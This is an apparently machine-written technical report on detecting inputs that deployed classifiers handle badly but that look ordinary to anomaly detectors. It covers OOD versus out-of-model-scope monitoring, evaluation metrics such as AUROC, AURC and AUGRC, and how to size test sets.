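# Detecting rare inputs that a deployed model handles badly but that look like ordinary data

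## What anomaly detectors measure and why a harmful input can look ordinary

An anomaly detector is a program that runs alongside a machine-learning model and raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the data the model learned from. People who deploy models in medicine or self-driving cars want one because models tend to fail on unfamiliar inputs, often while still returning an answer in the usual format and with the usual high confidence. An alarm lets someone discard the answer or hand the case to a human before harm occurs.

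An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source. A detector cannot determine the source from the input alone, so it uses a proxy, an anomaly score that rises as the input looks more unusual. It flags the input when the score passes a threshold.

Looking unusual and causing a wrong answer are different properties, and some inputs that cause wrong answers look normal. An embedded input is a rare input that the model tends to handle badly and that lies among ordinary data by the measure the monitor uses. Because this depends on the measure, the same photograph can be embedded for one monitor and an outlier for another.

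### From an input to an anomaly score

Consider a classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and trucks. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe such a network as two functions in a row. A feature extractor *e* turns the photograph *x* into a long list of numbers, its features, and training tends to place photographs of the same class near one another in this feature space. A final layer *c* then turns the features into one number per class. These class scores, *z = c(e(x))*, go by the name of logits, and the softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

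$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Suppose a classifier's logits for cat, dog and truck are 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The classifier predicts "cat", and its maximum softmax probability (MSP), which most people treat as its confidence, is 93.6%.

That figure is only a share among the available classes, so a classifier given a photograph of a teapot must still divide 100% among cat, dog and truck. Because the exponential grows so fast, raising the cat logit from 4 to 6 lifts the share to 99.1%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average MSP of 91%.

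A monitor can tap this process at any stage: the raw input, the features, the logits or the final probabilities. Whatever it taps, the decision has the same form, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, writes as a score *s* and a threshold λ:

$$\text{alarm if } s(x,f) \ge \lambda, \qquad \text{no alarm if } s(x,f) < \lambda$$

Here *f* is the monitored model. Some published scores use the opposite sign, with high values for ordinary inputs, and need to be negated to match this convention. The main families of detectors differ in what they use for *s*.

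Density scores come from a second model that estimates how probable each possible input is under the training data. The usual score is −log *p(x)*, which is large where training data are scarce. This score is well suited to the task in theory, but the density of something as complicated as an image is hard to estimate, and *Geometry over Density* (2026) reports that such models often rate OOD inputs as more probable than ordinary ones. Reconstruction scores, which are closely related, come from a network that learns to rebuild its training inputs from a compressed or partly masked version. The score is the network's error in rebuilding a new input, on the assumption that it rebuilds unfamiliar things badly.

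Distance scores work in feature space. The best-known one is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

$$D^2(x) = (e(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu)$$

where μ is the centre of the training features and Σ, their covariance matrix, records how much they vary in each direction and together. Take a new input that sits 2 units from the centre. If the training features have a standard deviation of 4 in that direction, the input is only half a standard deviation out, and nobody should worry. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the same 2 units put it four standard deviations out. Practitioners often compute one centre per class and keep the smallest distance. Others dispense with centres and measure how far away the input's *k*-th nearest training example lies.

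Confidence scores need no extra model. The simplest is 1 − MSP (maximum softmax probability), which is higher when the classifier is less confident in its answer. Common variants are entropy, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the classes, and the energy score, which summarizes the logits in a single number. All of these measure how uncertain the classifier is between the classes it already has, so they can miss an entirely new kind of input if the classifier confidently assigns it to one of those classes.

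The families of detectors measure different things, as a small experiment shows. In *Are All Outliers Alike?*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on two half-moons of points in the plane, one per class, and then added three clusters of outliers. Mahalanobis distance from a single overall centre caught the cluster that lay far from everything, but missed one that was far from each class taken separately and another near the boundary between the classes. Softmax confidence missed the far cluster. With thresholds that let 95% of ordinary points pass, the distance score caught 39% of the outliers, the confidence score 61%, and a combination of four scores 99.5%. The combination succeeded because every outlier in this two-dimensional toy example was unusual in at least one respect that the scores measured. Combining scores does not help detect an input that is unusual in none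 of those respects.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Judging a detector means comparing its alarms with the truth. Suppose that someone has checked 1,000 inputs by hand and found 50 bad cases, the ones that ought to raise an alarm, and 950 good ones:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad cases | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Good cases | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

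Recall is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be bad cases, here 30 of 125, or 24%. Precision most directly affects whoever answers the alarms, since at 24% about three in four alarms are false.

All three numbers depend on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how the detector ranks cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good case, with ties counted as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. If the detector in the table produced only "alarm" or "no alarm", the bad case would outrank the good one with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and tie with it with probability 0.42, giving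 an AUROC of 0.75.

AUROC does not show how much precision drops when bad cases are rare. Suppose the same detector runs on a stream with 5 bad cases for every 950 good ones. Its recall stays at 60%, its false positive rate stays at 10%, and its AUROC is unchanged, but it now flags 3 bad cases and 95 good ones, so its precision falls to about 3%. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size, and reported a measure based on precision beside it.

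OOD researchers often report "FPR95", the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass. The name confuses newcomers because these researchers treat ordinary inputs as the positive class. In the terms of the table above, FPR95 is the miss rate (one minus recall) at a false positive rate of 5%.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

The table did not define what makes a case bad. The literature gives two answers, that the classifier gets the input wrong or that the input comes from a different distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel posed predicting each of these as two related problems. An input can meet both criteria, only the first, only the second, or neither.

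| | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Usual input | No alarm, and none needed | No alarm, and the error goes through |
| Unusual input | Needless alarm | Useful alarm |

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of both unusual inputs that a model handles correctly and ordinary inputs that it gets wrong. Doubling the brightness of an image classifier's test photographs lowered its accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that flags every brightened photograph as out-of-distribution (OOD) would therefore reject about four correct answers for each error it stops. The classifier also got 6.3% of the unaltered test photographs wrong, although these were ordinary inputs.

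Even a perfect anomaly detector misses usual inputs that the model gets wrong, because it flags only unusual inputs. Catching them requires a detector with a different target. Guérin and colleagues propose detecting the model's errors directly, which they call out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection.

Many errors on ordinary inputs come with low confidence, so a confidence score can catch them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that maximum softmax probability (MSP) separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93. But the wrong answers still had an average MSP of 80%. Some errors on ordinary inputs are one-off mistakes, such as those caused by a smudged or mislabelled photograph, whereas embedded inputs are a kind of input that the model gets wrong repeatedly. This makes them more dangerous and, at least in principle, possible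 to find.

### Three ways for an input to be embedded

An input can belong to a hidden subgroup, a distinct kind of case within a labelled class that has no label of its own. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a "lung cancer" label, which covers solid and subsolid tumours, and central and peripheral ones. A model can do well on the common kinds and badly on a rare one with little effect on its overall accuracy, which the common kinds dominate. This is called hidden stratification, and the paper's most worrying example is a collapsed-lung detector that did much worse on patients without a chest drain, who were still waiting for treatment. A monitor that learned what is ordinary from the same training set has no basis for flagging such cases. They were in that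 set, so they are in-distribution by definition, and the monitor is correct not to flag them.

An input can also be new but overlap heavily with the training inputs. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) calls this adjacent OOD and gives the example of a familiar face with a new expression. If a classifier is trained to name expressions but has seen no surprised faces, any label it gives a surprised face will be wrong, even though nearly everything else in the picture, from the shape of the head to the lighting, matches the training set. To test detectors on such inputs, the paper withholds a random quarter of the classes in a single dataset and uses them as the OOD inputs. On faces, plain MSP reached an AUROC of 0.71, and several detectors trained without labels did little better than guessing. Yang, Yu and Desell also argue that almost no real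 system can rule out adjacent OOD inputs, because nobody can collect future data, such as images of diseases that have yet to appear.

In the remaining case, the input is new and plainly distinguishable, but the monitor's features erase the difference. Training a classifier favors features that separate its classes and does little to preserve anything else. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, point out that knowing an image is an X-ray helps to detect foreign inputs but does not help to tell one disease from another, so a network trained only on X-rays tends to drop that information. They imagine a model that classifies Barney, the purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because being purple never mattered in training. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes how familiar and foreign inputs can end up at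 the same location in feature space, where no score computed from the features can separate them. When Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Subtler changes can be lost in a similar way. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), distance-based detectors catch stark outliers but struggle with subtle differences in how a machine acquires an image, even when those differences degrade the model's performance.

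There is no sharp line between adjacent OOD and erased difference. Any human can distinguish a surprised face, and the label-free detectors failed on it partly because their features responded weakly to eyebrows and mouths. A more useful distinction is how much of the difference is visible in the raw input. A photograph of a digit sent to an X-ray model is obvious from the raw pixels, so a second set of features would be enough to detect it. If only the position of an eyebrow has changed, a replacement set of features helps only if it responds to eyebrows.

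Most published benchmarks test easier cases. Far OOD inputs differ from the training data in both content and style, such as when a classifier of handwritten digits receives colour photographs. Near OOD inputs resemble the training data in both respects but belong to other classes; the usual test pairs CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different categories. Valdenegro-Toro defines near and far by distance in feature space, whereas *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) uses similarity of meaning. These definitions can disagree. Dogs and cats are similar in meaning, but their distance in feature space depends on what the network had to learn.

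Benchmark labels can also be wrong. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) examined a traditional test suite for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found that the images labelled "far OOD" included a re-encoded duplicate of an ImageNet validation image. Detectors can also miss inputs that really are far OOD. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. Its uncertainty separated the two with an AUROC of 0.97, but some items of clothing still received very low uncertainty. Detectors help less as inputs get closer to the training data. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found that adding an OOD score to a confidence score improved reliability notably against far OOD inputs but only marginally against near ones. Hidden subgroups and adjacent OOD are even closer to the training data than those near OOD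 inputs.

### Early history

Survey statisticians met the problem before machine-learning researchers did. Statistical offices check survey returns for mistakes, and the standard method is to look for values in the tails of a distribution. In the late 1990s, Winkler's *Problems with Inliers* (US Census Bureau working paper RR98-05) drew attention to the mistakes this method misses. It defines an inlier as an erroneous value in the interior of a distribution. For example, if a warm afternoon's temperature of 25 degrees Celsius is entered as 25 in a Fahrenheit column, it looks like an ordinary reading from a cold day.

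Winkler's remedy was to change the comparison so that the inlier became an outlier. Plotting this year's figures against last year's may expose a company whose return looked normal among its peers. Separating large companies, whose figures follow a tighter pattern, from small ones exposes a value that looked normal in the combined data but falls outside the narrower band. Both methods need extra information, such as an earlier record or a category code, and fail without it. Winkler's inlier is a false record, whereas an embedded input may be an accurate photograph, with the error in the model's answer. Both go undetected because they lie among ordinary values in the data being checked.

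*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". They also supplied MSP as the baseline that later methods try to beat, and a simple test that treats one existing dataset as ordinary and another as foreign. In their own results, detection was worse when the foreign text was closer in style to the training text. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* distinguished words in tweets from newspaper words with an AUROC of 0.80. For words in weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire, the AUROC was only 0.61, and the tagger's average confidence on them was 93%. Many later methods kept the two-dataset design, which favours foreign inputs that look clearly different from the ordinary data.

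### An invented deployment

A subgroup hidden among ordinary inputs has little effect on the usual statistics. Suppose a classifier receives 100,000 inputs a day, of which 1,000 belong to such a subgroup. It errs on 40% of the subgroup and 1% of the other inputs.

| | Inputs per day | Error rate | Errors per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hidden subgroup | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| All other inputs | 99,000 | 1% | 990 |
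| Total | 100,000 | 1.39% | 1,390 |

Overall accuracy is 98.6%. It would have been 99.0% if the subgroup had been as easy as everything else, so the subgroup's extra errors lower accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Yet the subgroup makes up 1% of the traffic and accounts for 29% of the errors.

If an anomaly detector's threshold is set to produce 1,000 alarms a day, and its scores are unrelated to the subgroup or to the errors, the alarms are a random 1% of the traffic. They include about 10 inputs from the subgroup and about 14 errors overall, which gives a recall of 1% and a precision of 1.4%. If the same 1,000 alarms fell exactly on the subgroup, they would catch 400 errors, with a recall of 29% and a precision of 40%. The other 990 errors would still pass, scattered among inputs on which the model is nearly always right.

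## Defining the failures to catch and testing whether a monitor catches them

Building or judging a monitor starts with defining which inputs it should flag, because whether an alarm is correct depends on that definition. In the hypothetical deployment above, 1,000 alarms that fell exactly on the hidden subgroup stopped 400 wrong answers. The flagged inputs came from the same source as the training data, so a test that counts only out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as failures would score all 1,000 as false alarms.

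### Two definitions of an unsafe input

Guérin and colleagues, who proposed out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection, define both targets in the same notation. Let *f(x)* be the model's answer to an input *x* and Ω*(x)* the correct answer. The model's scope is the set of inputs that it gets right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect OMS monitor raises an alarm on every input outside this set and no others. A perfect OOD monitor does the same for the set of in-distribution inputs, $D_{ID}$.

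Unlike the OOD set, the OMS set depends on the model. Two networks trained on the same photographs make different mistakes, so each needs its own OMS test, and retraining a network changes which inputs its monitor has to catch. Both definitions allow any monitoring method, so the same maximum softmax probability (MSP) score can be tested against either one.

The term "out-of-model-scope" may have another meaning in aviation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses it for an input if the network's internal representation lacks the features that its final stage relies on. In this report, the term always means that the model's answer is wrong.

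When a model produces more than a label, "wrong" also needs a definition, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) points out for tasks such as predicting a quantity. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) monitored a network that draws a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They counted an image as a failure if the network missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it. A box matched if the area it shared with the runway's true box was at least 0.7 of the two boxes' combined area, whereas most applications use 0.5. A stricter threshold means more outputs count as failures, which changes the monitor's measured recall.

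### The unclear edge of "in-distribution"

Guérin and colleagues' first objection to the OOD target is that nobody can say where $D_{ID}$ ends. When they brightened their classifier's test photographs, its accuracy fell to 80.4% at twice the original brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. Any point on that scale could serve as the boundary, and none is obviously right. They also cite work showing that even ordinary test images almost never fall among the weighted averages of training images, so those averages can't define the boundary either. Only the training examples themselves are indisputably in-distribution (ID).

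Researchers handle this by convention, but their conventions conflict. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark suite for OOD detection, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because "dog" is still the right label. Guérin and colleagues count blurred photographs as OOD. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) compares the problem to the sorites paradox, in which grains are removed from a heap one at a time and no one can say when it stops being a heap. The paper grades test images by how far they differ from the training data in content and in appearance. Most detectors gained nearly 40% in AUROC between the smallest and largest differences in content, so a benchmark's designers can raise or lower scores by choosing where OOD begins.

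Detectors also react to changes that don't affect the model's answer. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes a photograph that a classifier labelled correctly with almost 100% confidence. Three detectors rated it more ordinary than 99% of the out-of-distribution (OOD) images. After a modest change in the photograph's appearance, the classifier still labelled it correctly, but the detectors rated it more ordinary than only 84%, 62% and 61% of the OOD images. If the goal is to catch wrong answers, this drop brings the photograph closer to being flagged by mistake.

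### What a perfect OOD detector misses

To find out how much the two targets differ in practice, Guérin and colleagues used classifiers for three collections of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains house-number digits. They paired each collection with nine OOD datasets. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the ordinary images, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the classifier fail. The 27 pairings, each used with two network architectures (DenseNet and ResNet), gave 54 scenarios.

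The first test simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flagged every image from the OOD dataset and no others, and measured the share of the classifier's errors it caught. For new classes, the median recall over 18 scenarios was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower for altered and adversarial images. Precision was perfect for new classes, because a classifier cannot correctly classify an image whose class it has no label for. Precision was considerably lower for the other two types, because the classifier still got many of those images right.

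These recall figures depend heavily on the mix of test data. Let π be the share of inputs that are OOD, *q* the model's error rate on them, and *e* its error rate on ordinary inputs. A perfect OOD detector catches all the errors in the first group and none in the second, so its recall is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\pi q}{\pi q + (1-\pi)e}$$

The CIFAR-10 classifier has *e* = 6.3%. For new classes *q* is 100%, and for photographs at double brightness it is 19.6%.

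| Share of inputs that are OOD | Recall of errors, new classes | Recall of errors, double brightness |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 94% | 76% |
| 10% | 64% | 26% |
| 1% | 14% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.3% |

The top row corresponds to a benchmark that pairs a test set with an altered copy of itself. Many deployed models receive a much smaller share of foreign inputs, so most of their errors fall on ordinary inputs, which even a perfect OOD detector would not flag. Anyone who reports recall from a mixed test set should therefore also report the share of foreign inputs in it.

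*Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) tested a range of detectors on CIFAR-10. All were much better at telling OOD images from correctly classified ordinary images than from misclassified ones. Some of the false alarms on an OOD benchmark are therefore model errors that an operator would want to stop, and tuning a detector to remove those alarms would make it protect the system less.

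The definition of failure also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across the 54 scenarios: Mahalanobis distance, MSP, the energy score, versions of the last two with ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values, and Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and flags whatever falls outside. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for the classifier's errors, but not for OOD inputs. ReAct's benefit was also easier to see on errors than on OOD inputs. For monitors that need a threshold, they used the threshold with the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so the comparison doesn't measure how well anyone could choose a threshold in advance.

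In the experiments, a simple change to the training data also raised recall slightly: leaving out inputs that the finished classifier gets wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that training data often contain such inputs, and that a monitor that learns from all the data treats them as safe. The CIFAR-10 ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. On a two-dimensional map of the features, many of the 127 lay far from the rest of their class, so a box that included them had to be much larger. Across the 54 scenarios, leaving such images out raised the mean recall of a simple Outside-the-Box monitor from 0.75 to 0.77. Mean precision stayed at 0.68 to two decimal places, though a statistical test detected a slight fall.

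### Where an OOD detector still earns its place

OOD detection is still useful when an input belongs to a class that was not in the model's training data. Every answer the model can give is then wrong, so the input deserves an alarm under either definition. A badly faulty sensor creates nearly the same situation, because the image may no longer contain the information the model needs.

Dario and colleagues, whose number includes Guérin, make this case with their runway detector. They ran three monitors. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude fell within the range for which its designers had specified the system. An OOD monitor measured four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and flagged extreme values. The OMS monitor drew boxes around the logits of correct detections in training and flagged logits outside them. On 2,212 synthetic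 images of runways absent from training, the network failed on 20.2%. Converted to recall and false positive rate, their results are:

| Monitor | Images flagged | Recall of failures | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 10.6% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 39% |

Flagging images at random would give a recall equal to the share flagged, so the first two monitors did hardly better than chance on these images, while the OMS monitor did about twice as well. Dario and colleagues call the three monitors complementary because the failures they catch add up. The false alarms nearly add up too, and the researchers concede that the system would reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

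Noise reversed the result. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, the network failed on 82% of images. The OOD monitor flagged every image, while the OMS monitor caught only 6% of the failures, probably because the noise disturbed the logits it used. However, the OOD monitor also rejected nearly every image under the mildest noise, although the network was right on 68% of them. Under a moderate frosted-glass blur, each monitor missed about 84% of the failures. Dario and colleagues recommend running the input checks first and the OMS monitor on whatever remains. How much harm a needless rejection does depends on the product. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a self-driving car on a highway cannot pause its perception while the images are unfamiliar.

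### Building a test from the model's own errors

A test for embedded inputs runs the model on labelled, ordinary data that neither the model nor the monitor was trained on, and records every wrong answer. The monitor should flag the inputs the model got wrong, and its false positive rate is how often it flags the ones the model got right. Training data are a poor substitute because a network makes far fewer mistakes on them than on new inputs. The list of errors has to be remade each time the model is retrained.

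The next step is to compute recall separately for each known group, such as each scanner, hospital or type of tumour. In the invented deployment, the hidden subgroup produced 400 errors a day and everything else produced 990. If a monitor caught 10% of the subgroup's errors and 70% of the rest, its overall recall would be 53%, which doesn't reveal the gap. Finding unlabelled groups requires separate methods. Guérin and colleagues also recommend including OOD inputs in tests of error detection. Their results belong in separate rows, one for each kind of shift, so that catching errors on many easy OOD images cannot offset missing them on ordinary ones.

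The test cases must not be used to choose the score, the features or the threshold, because doing so can inflate the result. In a study of how much an OOD score adds to a confidence score, Li and colleagues chose an OOD threshold for a CIFAR-100 classifier using its validation images, with CIFAR-10 as the foreign data. When they tested that threshold with handwritten digits as the foreign data, the F1 score for accepted answers was 24.9 out of 100. It would have been 30.3 if they had picked the threshold on the test data itself.

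Near-duplicate images can leak information between the training and validation sets even when the sets share no image. Dario and colleagues put all images of a runway in the same set, because they are too alike to split at random. The equivalent in medicine is to keep all of a patient's scans in the same set.

### Scoring a monitor over all thresholds

Researchers often compare confidence scores using a single figure that covers every threshold. This figure comes from selective classification, in which a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

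Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plot selective risk against coverage to obtain the risk-coverage curve. One of their CIFAR-100 classifiers erred on about 29% of images when it answered everything and on about 6% when it answered only the half it was most confident about. The area under this curve, AURC, summarizes it in a single number, and lower is better. With *n* inputs in order of confidence and $E_k$ errors among the first *k*,

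$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{E_k}{k}$$

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as the selective risk to expect if someone picked the coverage at random. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because the accepted inputs eventually include the model's errors as coverage rises. Excess AURC subtracts that unavoidable minimum.

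Suppose a model gets two of ten inputs wrong. Confidence score A ranks the wrong answers second and ninth, while score B ranks them fourth and sixth.

| Inputs answered (*k*) | A: errors so far | A: selective risk | B: errors so far | B: selective risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 |
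| 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 2 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.143 | 2 | 0.286 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.222 | 2 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.200 | 2 | 0.200 |
| Mean (AURC) | | 0.214 | | 0.174 |

The best possible ranking puts the two errors last and has an AURC of 0.031, so the excess AURC is 0.183 for A and 0.143 for B. B scores better on both AURC and excess AURC, but A ranks a right answer above a wrong one slightly more often, with an AUROC of 0.50 against 0.44. A's AURC is higher because its second-ranked input is an error. That error makes up half of the answers at the second step and a third at the next, and it contributes 0.193 of A's AURC of 0.214.

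Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose to divide by all inputs at every step instead of only the answered ones. They call the result generalized risk, the chance that a new input is both answered and wrong. The area under its curve is AUGRC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

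Here *a* is the model's accuracy and AUROC measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. With *a* = 0.8, A gets 0.10 and B gets 0.11, which restores the order. (Averaging $E_k/n$ over the ten rows gives 0.11 and 0.12, since ten steps only approximate a smooth curve.) Improving accuracy or the ranking always lowers AUGRC, but doesn't always lower AURC.

When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a method with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking scored better on AURC because its rival made a few very confident errors. Those errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled images, which is a good reason to give them less weight. But a confident error can equally be an embedded input, so someone should look at the most confident errors before relying on an average that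 could hide them. Once a monitor has a fixed threshold, its selective risk at that threshold is more relevant than AURC or AUGRC.

### Benchmarks that hold out one class

Researchers who lack real failures to test on often remove a class from a labelled dataset and treat it as the anomaly. They train a detector on the remaining classes without their labels, then test whether it ranks examples from the removed class as more unusual than the rest. The benchmark for adjacent out-of-distribution inputs also withholds classes.

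Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing the Test* that such results can lose their meaning. They held out each class in turn from three ten-class datasets and applied three standard anomaly detectors to the raw pixels and to the compressed codes of a network trained without labels. They measured class overlap as the share of each image's nearest neighbours that had a different label, which they call leakage. Neighbours picked at random from ten equally sized classes would give a leakage of 0.9.

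| Dataset | Leakage in pixels | Held-out classes with AUROC below 0.5, pixels | Held-out classes with AUROC below 0.5, codes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.24 | 3% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.76 | 43% | 50% |
| Imagenette (photographs) | 0.78 | 43% | 50% |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector rated the class left out of training as more ordinary than the classes it had learned from. Reversing the sign of the score would fix those cases but break the others, and nobody knows at deployment which kind of anomaly will arrive. Averaging over the classes hides the problem. If half the classes have an AUROC of 0.65 and half have 0.35, the mean is 0.5, the same as for a detector that cannot tell anomalies from ordinary data.

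Ascárate and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are stress tests of overlap and poor evidence of general anomaly detection. The benchmarks still have some value for embedded inputs, because overlap is the condition of interest there. A builder can report AUROC and leakage for each held-out class, and treat success on one class as evidence about that class only. The critique is based on three datasets and on detectors that learn without labels, so it may not apply to features from a trained classifier.

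### Counting errors and outliers together

A deployed model has to handle both its own errors and foreign inputs, and the best method for one may be poor for the other. Li and colleagues trained two CIFAR-100 classifiers, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into each other. The CutMix classifier was better at detecting foreign digits but worse at ranking its own errors, so testing these abilities separately did not show which classifier to deploy.

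Their proposal gives each input two scores, one for how ordinary it looks and one for confidence in the answer, and accepts the answer only if both pass their thresholds. An accepted answer is a failure if it is wrong or if the input is OOD. Selective risk becomes

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{accepted ID errors} + \text{accepted OOD inputs}}{\text{all accepted inputs}}$$

while coverage counts ID inputs only. DS-AURC, where DS stands for double scoring, takes the lowest risk available at each coverage and averages the results. DS-F1 is the best F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves. Both favoured the standard classifier over the CutMix one. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) had already given a theoretical reason for using two scores, with a proof that the best rejection rule must trade off catching misclassifications against separating ID from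 OOD inputs.

Li and colleagues prove that double scoring is never worse than single scoring on these measures, because the measures use the thresholds that perform best on the test labels. In their experiment with thresholds chosen on validation data, two scores reached an F1 of 26.0, against 24.9 for the OOD score alone and 24.4 for confidence alone. Choosing both thresholds on the test data would have raised the F1 to 31.9. That 5.9-point gain is several times the 1.1 points gained by adding confidence to the OOD score.

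Unlike a pure OOD benchmark, the joint measures count an embedded input as an error if the monitor lets it through. But they depend on the mix of the test set, so a rare group has little effect on them, and the monitor's recall on that group needs a separate estimate.

### How many failures a test needs

In the invented deployment, the hidden subgroup made up 1% of inputs and the model erred on 40% of it. A random test set of 5,000 inputs would contain about 50 members of the subgroup and 20 failures. If the monitor flags 12 of the 20, its measured recall is 60%, but another 20 failures could easily have given a different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: a procedure that produces such intervals captures the true value about 95% of the time. With few cases, Wilson's formula is a reasonable choice. For a measured recall $\hat p$ on *n* failures, with *z* = 1.96,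 the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The last two columns below show how large a random test set must be to contain each number of failures, on average, if the subgroup makes up one in 100 inputs or one in 1,000.

| Failures in test | Flagged | 95% interval for recall | Test inputs needed, 1 in 100 | Test inputs needed, 1 in 1,000 |
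|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 3 | 23–88% | 1,250 | 12,500 |
| 20 | 12 | 39–78% | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 60 | 50–69% | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| 400 | 240 | 55–65% | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

It is hard to tell a poor monitor from a good one with only five failures. Even if the monitor flags all five, the 95% confidence interval for the share of failures it catches extends down to 57%, or to 48% with a more cautious exact method. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many failures.

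The formula also assumes that the failures are independent. Dario and colleagues' 2,212 test images showed only 79 runways, and if the network fails on one runway from every angle, that runway's images provide much less evidence than the same number of independent images would. Resampling whole runways or patients gives a more realistic interval. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* argues that test sets cannot establish the very low error rates that safety-critical systems need, and that OOD detectors don't solve this problem because researchers measure their accuracy on test sets too.

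Once a subgroup has been identified, testers can collect its members deliberately instead of sampling at random. Finding about 100 failures in the subgroup then takes 250 inputs instead of 25,000. The members should come from the same places and conditions as in deployment, and testers should choose them without regard to whether the monitor flagged them. To calculate overall recall, testers then have to weight each group's recall by its real share of the errors. The monitor above caught 10% of the subgroup's errors and 70% of the others, so a test set that drew half its failures from each group would give a recall of 40% instead of the true 53%.

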